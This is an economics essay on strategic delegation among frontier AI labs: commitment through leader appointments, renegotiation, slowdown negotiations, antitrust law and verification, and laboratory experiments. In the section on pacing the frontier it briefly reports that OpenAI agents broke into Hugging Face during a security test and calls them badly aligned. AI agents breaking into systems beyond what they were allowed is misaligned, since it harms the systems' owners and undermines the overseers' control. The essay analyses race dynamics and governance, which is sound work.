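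Huck and Müller's participants came much closer to this equilibrium than to Bagwell's. Each condition had 20 first movers, who played five rounds with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, 13 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session with 11 first movers, it rose from 3 to 9. Second movers mostly trusted the report. In the noisy games, they resisted after only 16 of 212 reports of commitment.

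Students playing a game with four outcomes had far less to work out than a board does. They also knew exactly how often the report was wrong, and the first mover couldn't influence it. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that a commitment is worthless just because competitors see it imperfectly.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, offer a reason why commitment keeps its value. Results like Bagwell's assume that the second mover is certain what the first will do and so learns nothing by observing. In practice, people are rarely sure of a competitor's aims, beliefs or rationality, so they have reason to observe what the competitor does.

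They also consider a rival that either sees the first mover's choice accurately or doesn't see it at all. In their example, commitment raises the first mover's payoff from 6 to 7. Leaving randomised strategies aside, the first mover commits if the rival sees the choice at least three-quarters of the time, but not if the rival sees it two-thirds of the time or less.

Their players have only two actions each. In Example B, where speed can vary continuously, the value of an appointment declines gradually as the rival becomes less likely to see it. Suppose the rival has an even chance of learning which leader the owner has chosen and otherwise has to guess. The owner's best choice is then a leader who goes at 0.45. The rival slows to 0.27, and the owner gets 0.087, about 70% of the gain from a fully visible appointment. Incomplete information does less harm here than in Bagwell's game because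 any report the rival receives is accurate, so it can't dismiss an unwelcome one as a mistake.

Rivals may also have to spend money or effort to observe the appointment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, having to spend even a little can remove the whole benefit of commitment if players are fully rational, because a rival that is already sure what it would see won't spend anything to check. Commitment regains its value in that paper once players make occasional errors.

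In a race, the value of commitment depends on what the rival can observe. Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, found that commitment loses all its value in contests where the rival has to pay to see effort, but keeps its value in tournaments where the rival pays to see how effective that effort has been. Luck affects the result, so a rival that can predict a lab's effort perfectly can still learn from what the lab produces. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment regains its full value even in contests when the second mover can choose how much to spend on a more precise signal.

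A rival can easily learn who a lab's chief executive is, but it is harder to find out whether the lab is moving at the pace that person seems to favour.

### The owner's temptation to change course

Suppose the appointment in Example B has led the rival to slow to 0.2. The owner now gets 0.10, but it could get 0.14 by cutting its own lab's speed from 0.6 to 0.4. The owner therefore has a reason to appoint the racing-prone leader and then to restrain that leader as soon as the rival has slowed.

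In Example A, where only the winner can cause a disaster, the owner is instead tempted to cut safety after the appointment. It appoints a leader who always takes full safety, the rival raises its own safety to 0.82, and the owner gets 0.33. If the owner could then quietly cut its lab's safety to about 0.7, it would get about 0.43, and the risk of disaster would rise from 12% to 25%.

A rival who foresees the change will not respond to the appointment, so both examples return to the outcome with two faithful leaders. In Example A, this raises the risk of disaster back to 50%. In Example B, if neither owner can commit to keeping a racing-prone leader, the risk is less than half what it would otherwise be. Everyone is safer if boards that would appoint racing-prone leaders cannot commit to keeping them.

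Mutual caution is easier to maintain than caution by one lab. If both labs in Example A choose full safety, an owner gains 0.04 by secretly cutting its lab's safety, less than half of what it would gain if its lab were the only cautious one.

These gains depend on the rival failing to react. If the owner in Example B openly replaced its leader with a faithful one, the rival would speed up to 0.33 and the owner would end up with 0.056, less than the 0.10 it had before. If payoffs accrue evenly over time, an open replacement benefits the owner only if the rival needs more than about half of the remaining race to adjust. A private instruction to the leader is therefore the larger threat to the commitment, because rivals may not notice it for a long time.

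Economists study this problem as renegotiation. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considers a firm that tries to deter a competitor from entering by signing a contract with its workers that makes it a tougher opponent. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers can rewrite the contract when it benefits them both. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will, so the contract does not deter entry.

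Private information can keep the commitment credible. If the firm or the workers know something the other side doesn't, an agreement to cut production may fail because one side would have reason to misrepresent its position. Dewatripont finds that a commitment to produce excessively after entry can then be believable. By the same logic, a board might struggle to persuade a leader to slow down if only the leader knew how close the lab was to a breakthrough. *Commitment without Reputation* finds more generally that, if contracts are visible, a player who moves second gets the best payoff available from any strategy that would survive renegotiation.

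Letting rivals see the contract when it is signed may not be enough, though. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) presents a model in which owners announce their agents' contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret. A lab that publishes its leader's mandate is in a similar position, since competitors can read the mandate without knowing whether it still describes what the board wants.

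*Commitments with Third Parties* reaches a stricter conclusion about bargaining. An owner does better by hiring an agent than by bargaining in person only if the owner can cut off communication with the agent, or between the agent and the opponent. Schelling's buyer, whose board couldn't meet for months, satisfied the first condition, but few boards could stop talking to the person running their company.

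### What could hold an owner to the appointment

A commitment can last even if the owner could break it, as long as the owner would lose more than it gained by doing so. In Example B, the owner gains 0.04 by restraining the leader who goes at 0.6. If the owner would also lose at least 0.04 from overruling or dismissing that leader, for example because key researchers would leave too, the rival can count on the leader to stay in charge. If the loss would be smaller, the owner can still commit to a less extreme leader.

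| Cost of overruling or dismissing the leader | Fastest believable leader | Rival's speed | Owner's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.089 |
| 0.04 or more | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

A quarter of the full penalty gives the owner three-quarters of the full gain. Example A requires a larger penalty because the owner of the fully cautious leader would gain about 0.09 by going back on the appointment, slightly more than it gained by making it.

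How hard it is to dismiss a leader may have little to do with the board's legal powers. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to accept his return within days. Appointing a leader whom staff and investors would follow if dismissed is a strong commitment, but the board may be unable to end it when it has a good reason to.

Several other arrangements could hold an owner to its choice, and each has its own weakness.

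| Device | What rivals can see | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay contract | Little, unless the company has to publish it | The board and the leader privately agree new terms |
| Known character | Past decisions and public statements | The board overrules the leader, or the leader changes |
| Founder's voting control | The voting rules, if the company discloses them | The founder changes course, or investors withhold money |
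| Trust or nonprofit board that appoints the leader | Its rules and members, if public | New members arrive, or investors and staff apply pressure |

A contract can specify the exact size of a bonus, and listed companies in the United States have had to disclose executive pay in more detail since 2006. But a contract can reward only what the parties can measure. Englmaier argues that when regulation or measurement problems rule out a distorted contract, appointing a manager of a suitable type can replace it. A board could not enforce a clause requiring its chief executive to fear a catastrophe more than the investors do, but it could appoint someone who already does.

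A leader's character also seems harder to renegotiate than a bonus, which two people can rewrite in an afternoon. But a board can pay a leader to act against a conviction. The racing-prone leader in Example B values the rewards of speed 1.4 times as much as the owner does. Once the rival has slowed to 0.2, slowing from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers this leader's payoff by 0.01 and raises the owner's by 0.03. If the two can compare these amounts in money, a secret payment of 0.02 from the owner to the leader leaves both better off, and the rival has slowed in response to a threat that no longer exists. A leader whom no bonus could sway would be a better commitment than one whose ambitions were equally strong but negotiable.

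It also matters whether the leader differs from the owner in values or in beliefs. Englmaier's overoptimistic managers correct their mistake as soon as they see both firms' actual costs. A leader who goes slowly only because of a pessimistic forecast may speed up when the forecast proves wrong, while one who gives more weight to other people's losses has no such reason to change.

**Founder control.** Shares with extra votes can let a founder keep control after selling most of the company. Investors who accept such terms have in effect made an appointment they can't reverse, which is close to what Schelling's argument requires. Rivals then know who will make the decisions but may still misjudge what the founder wants. Investors also have influence beyond their votes if the lab constantly needs new money for computing power.

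A trust or nonprofit board gives the power of dismissal to people who don't feel the investors' temptation. In Example A, trustees who cared only about avoiding disaster would leave the cautious leader alone, because cutting safety would double the risk. In Example B, they would want to restrain a leader prone to racing. Such a body can therefore make restraint more believable and a threat to race less believable. But rivals must also believe that the trustees will use their power under pressure, and rivals can't learn that from the trust's rules.

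### Pretence and change

An owner would prefer a faithful leader whom the rival mistakes for a strategic one to an actual strategic leader. In Example B, a faithful leader whom the rival believes to be racing-prone can go at 0.4 while the rival goes at 0.2, giving the owner 0.14 instead of 0.10. In Example A, a faithful leader with a false reputation for total caution gives the owner 0.43 instead of 0.33. Rivals therefore have reason to distrust what a new leader says about pace or safety. Candidates also have reason to claim whichever attitude the board is looking for.

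Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Delaying a profitable release is a smaller sacrifice for a safety-minded leader than for someone pretending to be one, because the safety-minded leader also values the delay. Decisions made years before the appointment are even more persuasive, because the person had less reason to perform for the current rivals. But even a genuine record may come from a university or a smaller company, where the person faced none of the pressures of a close race.

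A sincere leader who receives company shares, answers to investors and spends every day on the competition may also gradually come to want what the owner wants. A moderate shift would not ruin the strategy. Suppose the leader in Example B comes to value the rewards of speed 1.2 times as much as the owner does, instead of 1.4 times, and the rival notices. The leader then chooses a speed of 0.47, and the owner still gets 0.089. This shift halves the difference between the leader's aims and the owner's but removes only a quarter of the owner's gain from the appointment.

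If the rival doesn't notice the shift, the owner temporarily does better than with the original leader, because the rival is still holding back in response to a leader who no longer wants to race as hard. For a safety-minded leader in Example A, the same unnoticed shift brings back the hidden cut in safety, even though no one ordered it. A cost of dismissal doesn't protect against such shifts, because the leader stays in the job.

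## Leaders who negotiate a slowdown

The leaders in the earlier examples compete but never negotiate. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic publicly proposed that the frontier labs coordinate to slow down. An agreement could leave every owner better off than if each lab held back on its own. It also gives owners a new reason to appoint a leader who doesn't share their aims, and if every owner does this, the agreement achieves much less.

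### Why a reluctant negotiator gets better terms

Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental agreements, where voters or governments choose their negotiator. Segendorff (1998), in *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining*, considers two nations that each appoint an agent to bargain over a public good, which benefits both nations whoever pays for it. Both appoint agents whose preferences differ from their own. An agent who cares little about the shared good has little to lose if the talks fail, so the other side has to offer more.

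In an illustrative example with two labs, restraint of r lowers the payoff of a lab's owner by r²/2, and each unit of restraint by either lab raises both owners' payoffs by 1. Without negotiation, each lab chooses r = 1, where the loss from a little more restraint would cancel its own owner's gain, and each owner gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Faithful leaders who negotiate also count the benefit to the other owner, so they agree on r = 2 for each lab, and each owner gets 4 − 2 = 2.

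Now suppose owner 1 appoints a leader who values restraint at only 0.4 per unit. The two leaders can arrange side payments between the labs, and they split the gains from agreement equally. If the talks fail, each leader sets their own lab's restraint, so lab 1 chooses 0.4 and lab 2 chooses 1. If the talks succeed, both labs choose 1.4.

| Leader's own payoff | Leader 1 (values restraint at 0.4) | Leader 2 (faithful) |
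| --- | --- | --- |
| If the talks fail | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| From the agreement, before any payment | 0.14 | 1.82 |
| After lab 2 pays lab 1 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.19 |

Leader 1 would refuse the agreement without a payment. Owner 1 also receives the payment but values the restraint in full, so it gets 1.82 + 0.63 = 2.45. Owner 2 gets 1.19, which is less than the 1.5 it would get if nobody negotiated and both leaders were faithful, but more than the 0.90 it would get against this opponent without an agreement.

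Owner 2 can do the same. When both owners choose the leader who serves them best, each appoints someone who values restraint at 4/7, or about 0.57. The labs then agree on 8/7 each, and each owner gets a payoff of 1.63. An agreement between faithful leaders would have raised each owner's payoff by 0.5, but choosing leaders strategically eliminates about 73% of that gain.

Owners make these appointments only because the leaders will negotiate. Without talks, a lab's restraint equals its leader's valuation, whatever the rival does. The slope of the rival's response is therefore zero, and by the sign rule each owner would want a faithful leader.

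The reluctant leaders also stay in charge if the talks collapse. Each lab then holds back by only 0.57, and each owner gets 0.98. If the chance of collapse is more than about one in five, the owners would do better with faithful leaders and no talks.

More labs make the problem worse. If every lab has to agree for the deal to go ahead, strategic appointments destroy about 83% of the possible gain with three labs and 93% with five.

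In *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) model elections in which voters may support politicians who are less green than the voters themselves. In the extreme case of global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and the agreement achieves nothing. They also find that if governments cannot negotiate at all, politicians can be greener, the damage lower and the median voter better off than when they can. An AI disaster that would harm everyone resembles global pollution more than local smog, so this result is a serious warning for talks between labs.

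Avoiding talks doesn't always remove the problem. In Siqueira (2003), *International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics*, delegation can leave the median voter worse off even though countries set their environmental taxes independently. Example B, where a rival speeds up when a lab slows down, has the same problem.

### Who decides if the talks fail

The outcome of slowdown talks depends heavily on whether the negotiator also runs the lab. Segendorff compares agents who decide their own side's contribution if talks fail with weaker agents who lack that power. Both principals do better with weak agents than with no talks. Principals do worse with powerful agents than with weak ones, and sometimes worse than with no talks.

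In the restraint example, suppose each owner still decides how much restraint the lab adopts if talks fail, and would set it at 1. A reluctant negotiator is then less of a threat, because the lab would no longer abandon most of its restraint if talks failed. Each owner sends someone who values restraint at 0.75, the labs agree on restraint of 1.5, and each owner gets a payoff of 1.88.

But owners might not keep the decision themselves. If only one owner publicly hands it to its negotiator, that owner gets 2.02 and the other gets 1.48. If both do, each owner's payoff returns to 1.63. This is another prisoner's dilemma. It fits Segendorff's finding in a second paper, *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, that principals choose agents who are fairly uninterested in the public good and give them all the power, which harms at least one of the principals.

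A lab that sends its chief executive has largely made this choice. It could instead send a chief scientist or head of policy with a narrow mandate, but the other side would need to believe that this person had no say over what happened afterwards.

### Contracts that support cooperation

Delegation can also help owners cooperate. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that owners can sustain cooperation through their agents' contracts if everyone can see those contracts.

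In the restraint example, each owner could publicly promise its leader a fixed bonus if the owner's payoff reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If both labs choose restraint of 2, both leaders earn the bonus without the labs having to negotiate. Suppose one owner switches to a faithful leader, who cuts restraint to 1. The other owner's payoff can then be at most 1.5, so its leader can't earn the bonus and has no reason to choose restraint of 2. If that leader also drops to 1, the owner who switched gets 1.5 instead of 2.

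The arrangement relies on goodwill to make a leader choose 2, because the leader collects the bonus for any restraint between 0 and 2 as long as the rival chooses 2. It also requires the contracts to be public and to stay in force. Still, the example shows that owners may want a leader whose restraint depends on the rival's, like the leader with an enmity of 0.5 in Example A. The reluctant negotiator is the best choice only when a lab can sell its restraint.

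### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The letter came after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that labs might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

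On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

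- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

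Critics had attacked Anthropic's motives before the September essay. After the company raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Musk, for one, would never slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accused Amodei of regulatory capture, that is, of seeking safety rules that would protect established companies from competitors.

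### Whom owners would want at the table

In the bargaining models, if labs could trade restraint for money or favours, each owner would want a leader well known for doubting that restraint is worth much. Such a reputation would benefit the owner, up to a point, because the other labs would have to offer more to bring that lab in. Giansiracusa's remark about Musk describes this kind of reputation, though he meant it as an argument that a pause was impossible.

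An enthusiast has the opposite effect. Suppose owner 1 in the restraint example appoints a leader who values restraint at 1.5, while owner 2's leader is faithful. The labs agree on 2.5 each, more than either owner wants, and lab 1 pays lab 2 for its cooperation. Owner 1 gets 0.94 and owner 2 gets 2.81. An owner who cared only about its own payoff would rather have no talks. People outside the labs might welcome the agreement, since they would get the most restraint of any case so far and pay nothing for it.

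This makes it hard to explain Amodei's essay as a way of getting better terms from other labs. Someone bargaining over restraint would play down its value and would be unlikely to start with a unilateral commitment. That is weak evidence that he meant what he wrote. It doesn't rebut the charge of regulatory capture, because a chief executive who expected new rules to hurt rivals more than Anthropic would also have reason to sound enthusiastic.

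The prediction also assumes that a board can appoint a leader for the talks alone. In practice the same person has to compete if the talks fail, hire researchers who may care about safety, and deal with regulators. In Example A, where a cautious lab makes its rival more careful, a leader who doubts the value of restraint would harm the owner whenever the labs weren't negotiating.

The timing of appointments also matters. In Spycher's model of climate treaties, principals can get the best possible outcome for themselves if they first appoint agents, who then decide whether to join. In the version with weaker delegation, strategic appointments cancel out every attempt to attract more members with a less ambitious treaty. This suggests being wary of a lab board that signs up to a slowdown and then looks for a new chief executive.

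### Side payments and common limits

Amodei's three steps don't include payments between labs. Paying a competitor to hold back would look a lot like cartel behavior. Labs could still trade in other ways, such as by sharing computing power or letting one lab slow down less than the rest.

Ruling out payments does little by itself to help the owners. In the restraint example, a reluctant leader can still insist that the other lab hold back more. If both owners appoint strategically, they choose leaders who value restraint at 0.6, the labs agree on restraint of 1.2 each, and each owner gets 1.68, only slightly more than with payments.

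A common limit works much better. If any agreement must set the same limit for both labs, with no payments, a reluctant leader cannot extract concessions. Appointing one can only move the limit away from 2, the level both owners like best. Each owner is then content with a faithful leader and gets 2.

This result depends on the labs being alike. If one owner wanted a strict limit and the other a loose one, each would have reason to appoint a leader with more extreme views than its own, to move the limit closer to the one it wants. Altamirano Cabrera (2008) finds this pattern in agreements between two unequal countries without transfers. Voters in one country elect a government greener than the median voter, while voters in the other elect one that is less green. The agreement still reduces pollution compared with no cooperation, a more encouraging result than the one for global pollution.

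Pachocki has proposed something close to a common limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each lab would adopt shared limits based on several measurements, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which among other things teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

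A lab that did most of its work in the second stage might therefore find a limit on loss easy to accept. Adding measures would close that gap, but it would also give leaders more to trade. One lab might accept a tight limit on loss in return for a loose one on something else, and owners would again have a reason to appoint a hard bargainer.

### Governments and antitrust law

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on September 12, and that the agreement reduces the value of AI subscriptions. The plaintiffs, who hope to represent subscribers nationwide, don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also accept that companies may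 ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay suggested that the government mediate between the labs or at least grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but that labs needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said at a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

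The legal risk could matter even if the companies win. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together on safety even when the benefits are clear. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

In the restraint example, the plaintiffs' rule would allow each lab to choose 1 but forbid an agreement on 2. This ban lowers each owner's payoff by 0.5 if the leaders are faithful, but by only 0.13 if they are strategically chosen and can trade side payments, because the agreement they would have reached is so weak. A waiver that merely permitted talks might therefore achieve little.

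A government could do more by deciding what happens if the talks fail. Suppose it would then impose restraint of 1.5 on both labs. A reluctant leader can no longer threaten to go much faster, so owners appoint nearly faithful leaders.

| Terms of the talks | Each leader's value for restraint | Restraint per lab | Each owner's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No talks | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Side payments; leaders decide if talks fail | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
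| No side payments; leaders decide if talks fail | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| Side payments; owners impose 1 if talks fail | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| Side payments; government imposes 1.5 if talks fail | 0.88 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Common limit, no side payments | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

The labs have to believe the threat. In September 2026 they had little reason to expect Washington to impose restraint if they failed to agree, because the president opposed regulation. The example also leaves out that if the government did set the rules, owners would have a reason to appoint leaders who are good at lobbying it.

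### What verification can fix

Every case in the table assumes that labs keep their promises, so better verification wouldn't change which leaders the owners appoint. But without verification there may be no agreement worth negotiating. Reluctant leaders make verification more necessary, because the leader who drives the harder bargain also has more to gain by breaking it. In the deal between the leader who values restraint at 0.4 and the faithful one, both labs promise restraint of 1.4. If each could secretly return to the restraint it would choose without a deal, the reluctant leader would gain 0.5 and the faithful one only 0.08.

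Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI labs, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest embedded evaluators, so that rivals learn of hidden progress sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power.

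An early trial of outside assessment shows how much rivals would have to take on trust. METR's evaluators had extensive access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. A competing lab deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain would see METR's conclusions and a description of what was missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

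## What experiments and company data show

An owner gains from a strategic appointment only if the leader changes what the company does and rivals respond as the owner hoped. To explain real appointments this way, we also need evidence that owners choose leaders with that response in mind. Company data provide fairly good evidence that leaders change what companies do. But rivals in laboratory experiments have mostly not backed down as the theory predicts, and only one study of company data comes close to showing that owners chose leaders with rivals in mind.

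### Sending someone else to bargain

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested the use of delegates in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was mandatory or optional.

The proposer doesn't use the delegate to commit to anything, so commitment can't explain this result. The reason may be that responders hesitate to punish a low offer when rejecting it would also cost the delegate money. Owners may therefore gain from acting through someone else even when the appointment doesn't change what anyone expects.

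Delegation instead reduced responders' share when proposers couldn't see the delegate's terms, because proposers expected the delegate to accept low offers. Koçkesen and Ok had argued that a proposer who unexpectedly meets an agent should infer that the agent is tough, but the participants seem to have inferred the reverse. A board that hires a hard-liner on private terms therefore can't count on rivals to realize that the new leader is a hard-liner.

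### Rivals who refused to back down

The most direct test of the output game is Huck, Müller and Normann's *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (2004). They assigned 72 students in Berlin to be owners or managers of competing firms. Each owner chose whether to pay the manager for profit alone or to add a sales bonus set at the level the theory predicts. Everyone in the market saw both contracts before the managers chose their outputs.

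In the underlying model, offering the bonus is the better choice whatever the rival does. It raises an owner's profit from 400 to 448 if the rival pays for profit alone, and from 256 to 288 if the rival also offers the bonus. But in the three versions of the experiment, each lasting 15 "years", owners offered it only 18%, 16% and 27% of the time. In the second version, nobody offered it in the last five years.

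The managers' behaviour explains why. The table shows average outputs, with the theory's predictions in the first column.

| | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year, four decisions a year | New rival each year, one decision a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit-only manager, profit-only rival | 20 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Profit-only manager, rival with bonus | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
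| Manager with bonus, profit-only rival | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |

In theory, a manager paid only on profit should have cut output by 4 units when facing an aggressive rival. In two versions of the experiment, these managers raised it by 3 or 4 units, and in the third they hardly changed it. Managers with bonuses produced less than predicted. When firms faced the same rival throughout, the only owner to offer the bonus earned 293 on average. By the model's demand formula, that owner would have earned roughly 420 if neither had offered it.

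Huck and colleagues think ordinary cooperation between owners explains part of this. But cooperation usually declines over time in such experiments, while here the bonus became rarer in two versions and didn't become significantly more common in the third. They suggest that managers disliked earning less than their counterparts and gave up some pay to prevent it. Similar behaviour appears in experiments where one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own. The second firm sometimes produces more when the first does, although it would earn more by producing less.

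These results contradict the prediction about output competition but fit the sign rule. The rivals didn't back down, so owners were right to prefer the profit-only contract. Some owners might have done better with a restrained manager, but the experiment didn't offer that option.

A lab's board therefore can't predict a rival's response by calculating which response would be most profitable. A rival leader who hates falling behind may speed up when a rational competitor would slow down. However, the managers in this experiment were students choosing among four output levels, and a real chief executive who kept sacrificing profit to punish a competitor might have to justify this to the board.

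### A wider choice of contracts

Later experiments gave owners more freedom. In *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016) grouped 144 students in Spain into 72 owner-manager pairs, which stayed together for 50 periods. Each owner could reward either revenue or the difference between the two firms' profits, and could give the firm's own profit any weight from 0 to 1.

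Owners chose the relative-profit contract 72% of the time. Its share rose from below 40% in the first period to nearly 90% in the last, as the theory predicts. Owners chose it no more often in the version where they saw each other's contract type before setting the weights. The researchers conclude that owners picked the contract that paid best when both used it, and that committing to it in advance made no difference.

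Only 4% to 6% of contracts in the Spanish experiment rewarded profit alone, compared with about three-quarters or more in the Berlin experiment. This is weaker support for strategic delegation than it appears, because the owners had different options. Berlin owners chose between two contracts, one of which was pure profit, while Spanish owners chose among 101 weights, and only a weight of exactly 1 counted as pure profit. The Spanish owners' average weights were between 0.47 and 0.62 under every combination of contracts, whereas the theory predicts anything from 0 to 1 depending on the combination. Many owners may have chosen a weight near the middle as a compromise between two goals.

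The managers' decisions are more informative. Managers could see both their own contract and their rival's, but they responded weakly to their own and not detectably to their rival's. When both firms used relative-profit contracts, moving a manager's contract from full weight on profit to none raised output by about 28 units on an average of 359. The model's equilibrium formula predicts a rise of about 170 for the average rival contract. The estimated effect of the rival's contract was not significant and had the opposite sign to the model's prediction.

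Output was well above the predicted level, so owners did badly. When both owners used relative-profit contracts, they earned about 59% less than the equilibrium profit for the contracts they had chosen. An earlier summary of the research, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), reported that output didn't respond to contract terms at all, so even the effect of a manager's own contract may depend on how researchers analyse the data.

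Practice might bring owners' behaviour closer to the theory. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Du, Heywood and Ye in which one owner wanted profit and the other wanted to maximise social welfare. The results partly matched the predicted equilibrium, but only once the owners had practised with computerised managers. A board chooses a chief executive at most once every few years, so it gets little practice.

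### An AI race in the laboratory

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment that resembles an AI race more closely than these markets do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how people respond to a rival who cuts corners. Nobody in the experiment appoints a leader, so it can't show whether owners delegate strategically.

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them, with each person representing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

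Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, in which the winner would lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The difference between 64% and 56% is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10% group later, and about two-thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The differences between groups are not significant once the analysis accounts for nationality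 and other characteristics.

The payoffs help explain why a high maximum risk didn't deter people. In the 90% group, two players who were always safe would each expect 59 points, while two who were always unsafe would each expect about 7. But even there, a player facing an always-safe rival could expect about 97 by taking a single unsafe step, which was enough to win the whole prize by half a step and carried only a small part of the maximum risk. As in Example A, where only the winner can cause a disaster, a player known to be safe no matter what would have been easy to exploit.

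**The rival's last move** was the best predictor of unsafe choices in the main analysis. In the simpler models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. That would raise an even chance to about 70%. The figure may overstate the direct effect, because two players who influence each other tend to settle into the same habits. In the preregistered type of model, which allows each pair its own general tendency, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

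**Falling behind.** The evidence that falling behind leads people to make unsafe choices is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players in a pair had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in the other (p = 0.113). Only the first estimate is significant, and only just. But among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to make another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. It would be unwise to choose a lab leader on the assumption that those who fall behind always take more risks.

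If labs behave as these participants did, each speeds up when the other does. The sign rule then implies that an owner who is hurt by a rival's speed should want a safety-minded leader. But this leader should also be willing to respond when the rival cuts corners, because otherwise the rival may take the half-step lead. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A shared danger might produce a different response, as it does in Example B.

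### Choosing a leader for temperament

Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This measure of risk attitude did not significantly predict unsafe choices. The best estimate is that participants who chose bolder gambles made very slightly fewer unsafe choices. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, going from the safest gamble to the boldest would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to only about 56%.

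People's first-round choices predicted their later behavior somewhat better. Those who began with an unsafe choice had odds of making unsafe choices later that were about a third higher. The link weakened and was no longer clearly significant once the analysis included the rival's moves and the state of the race.

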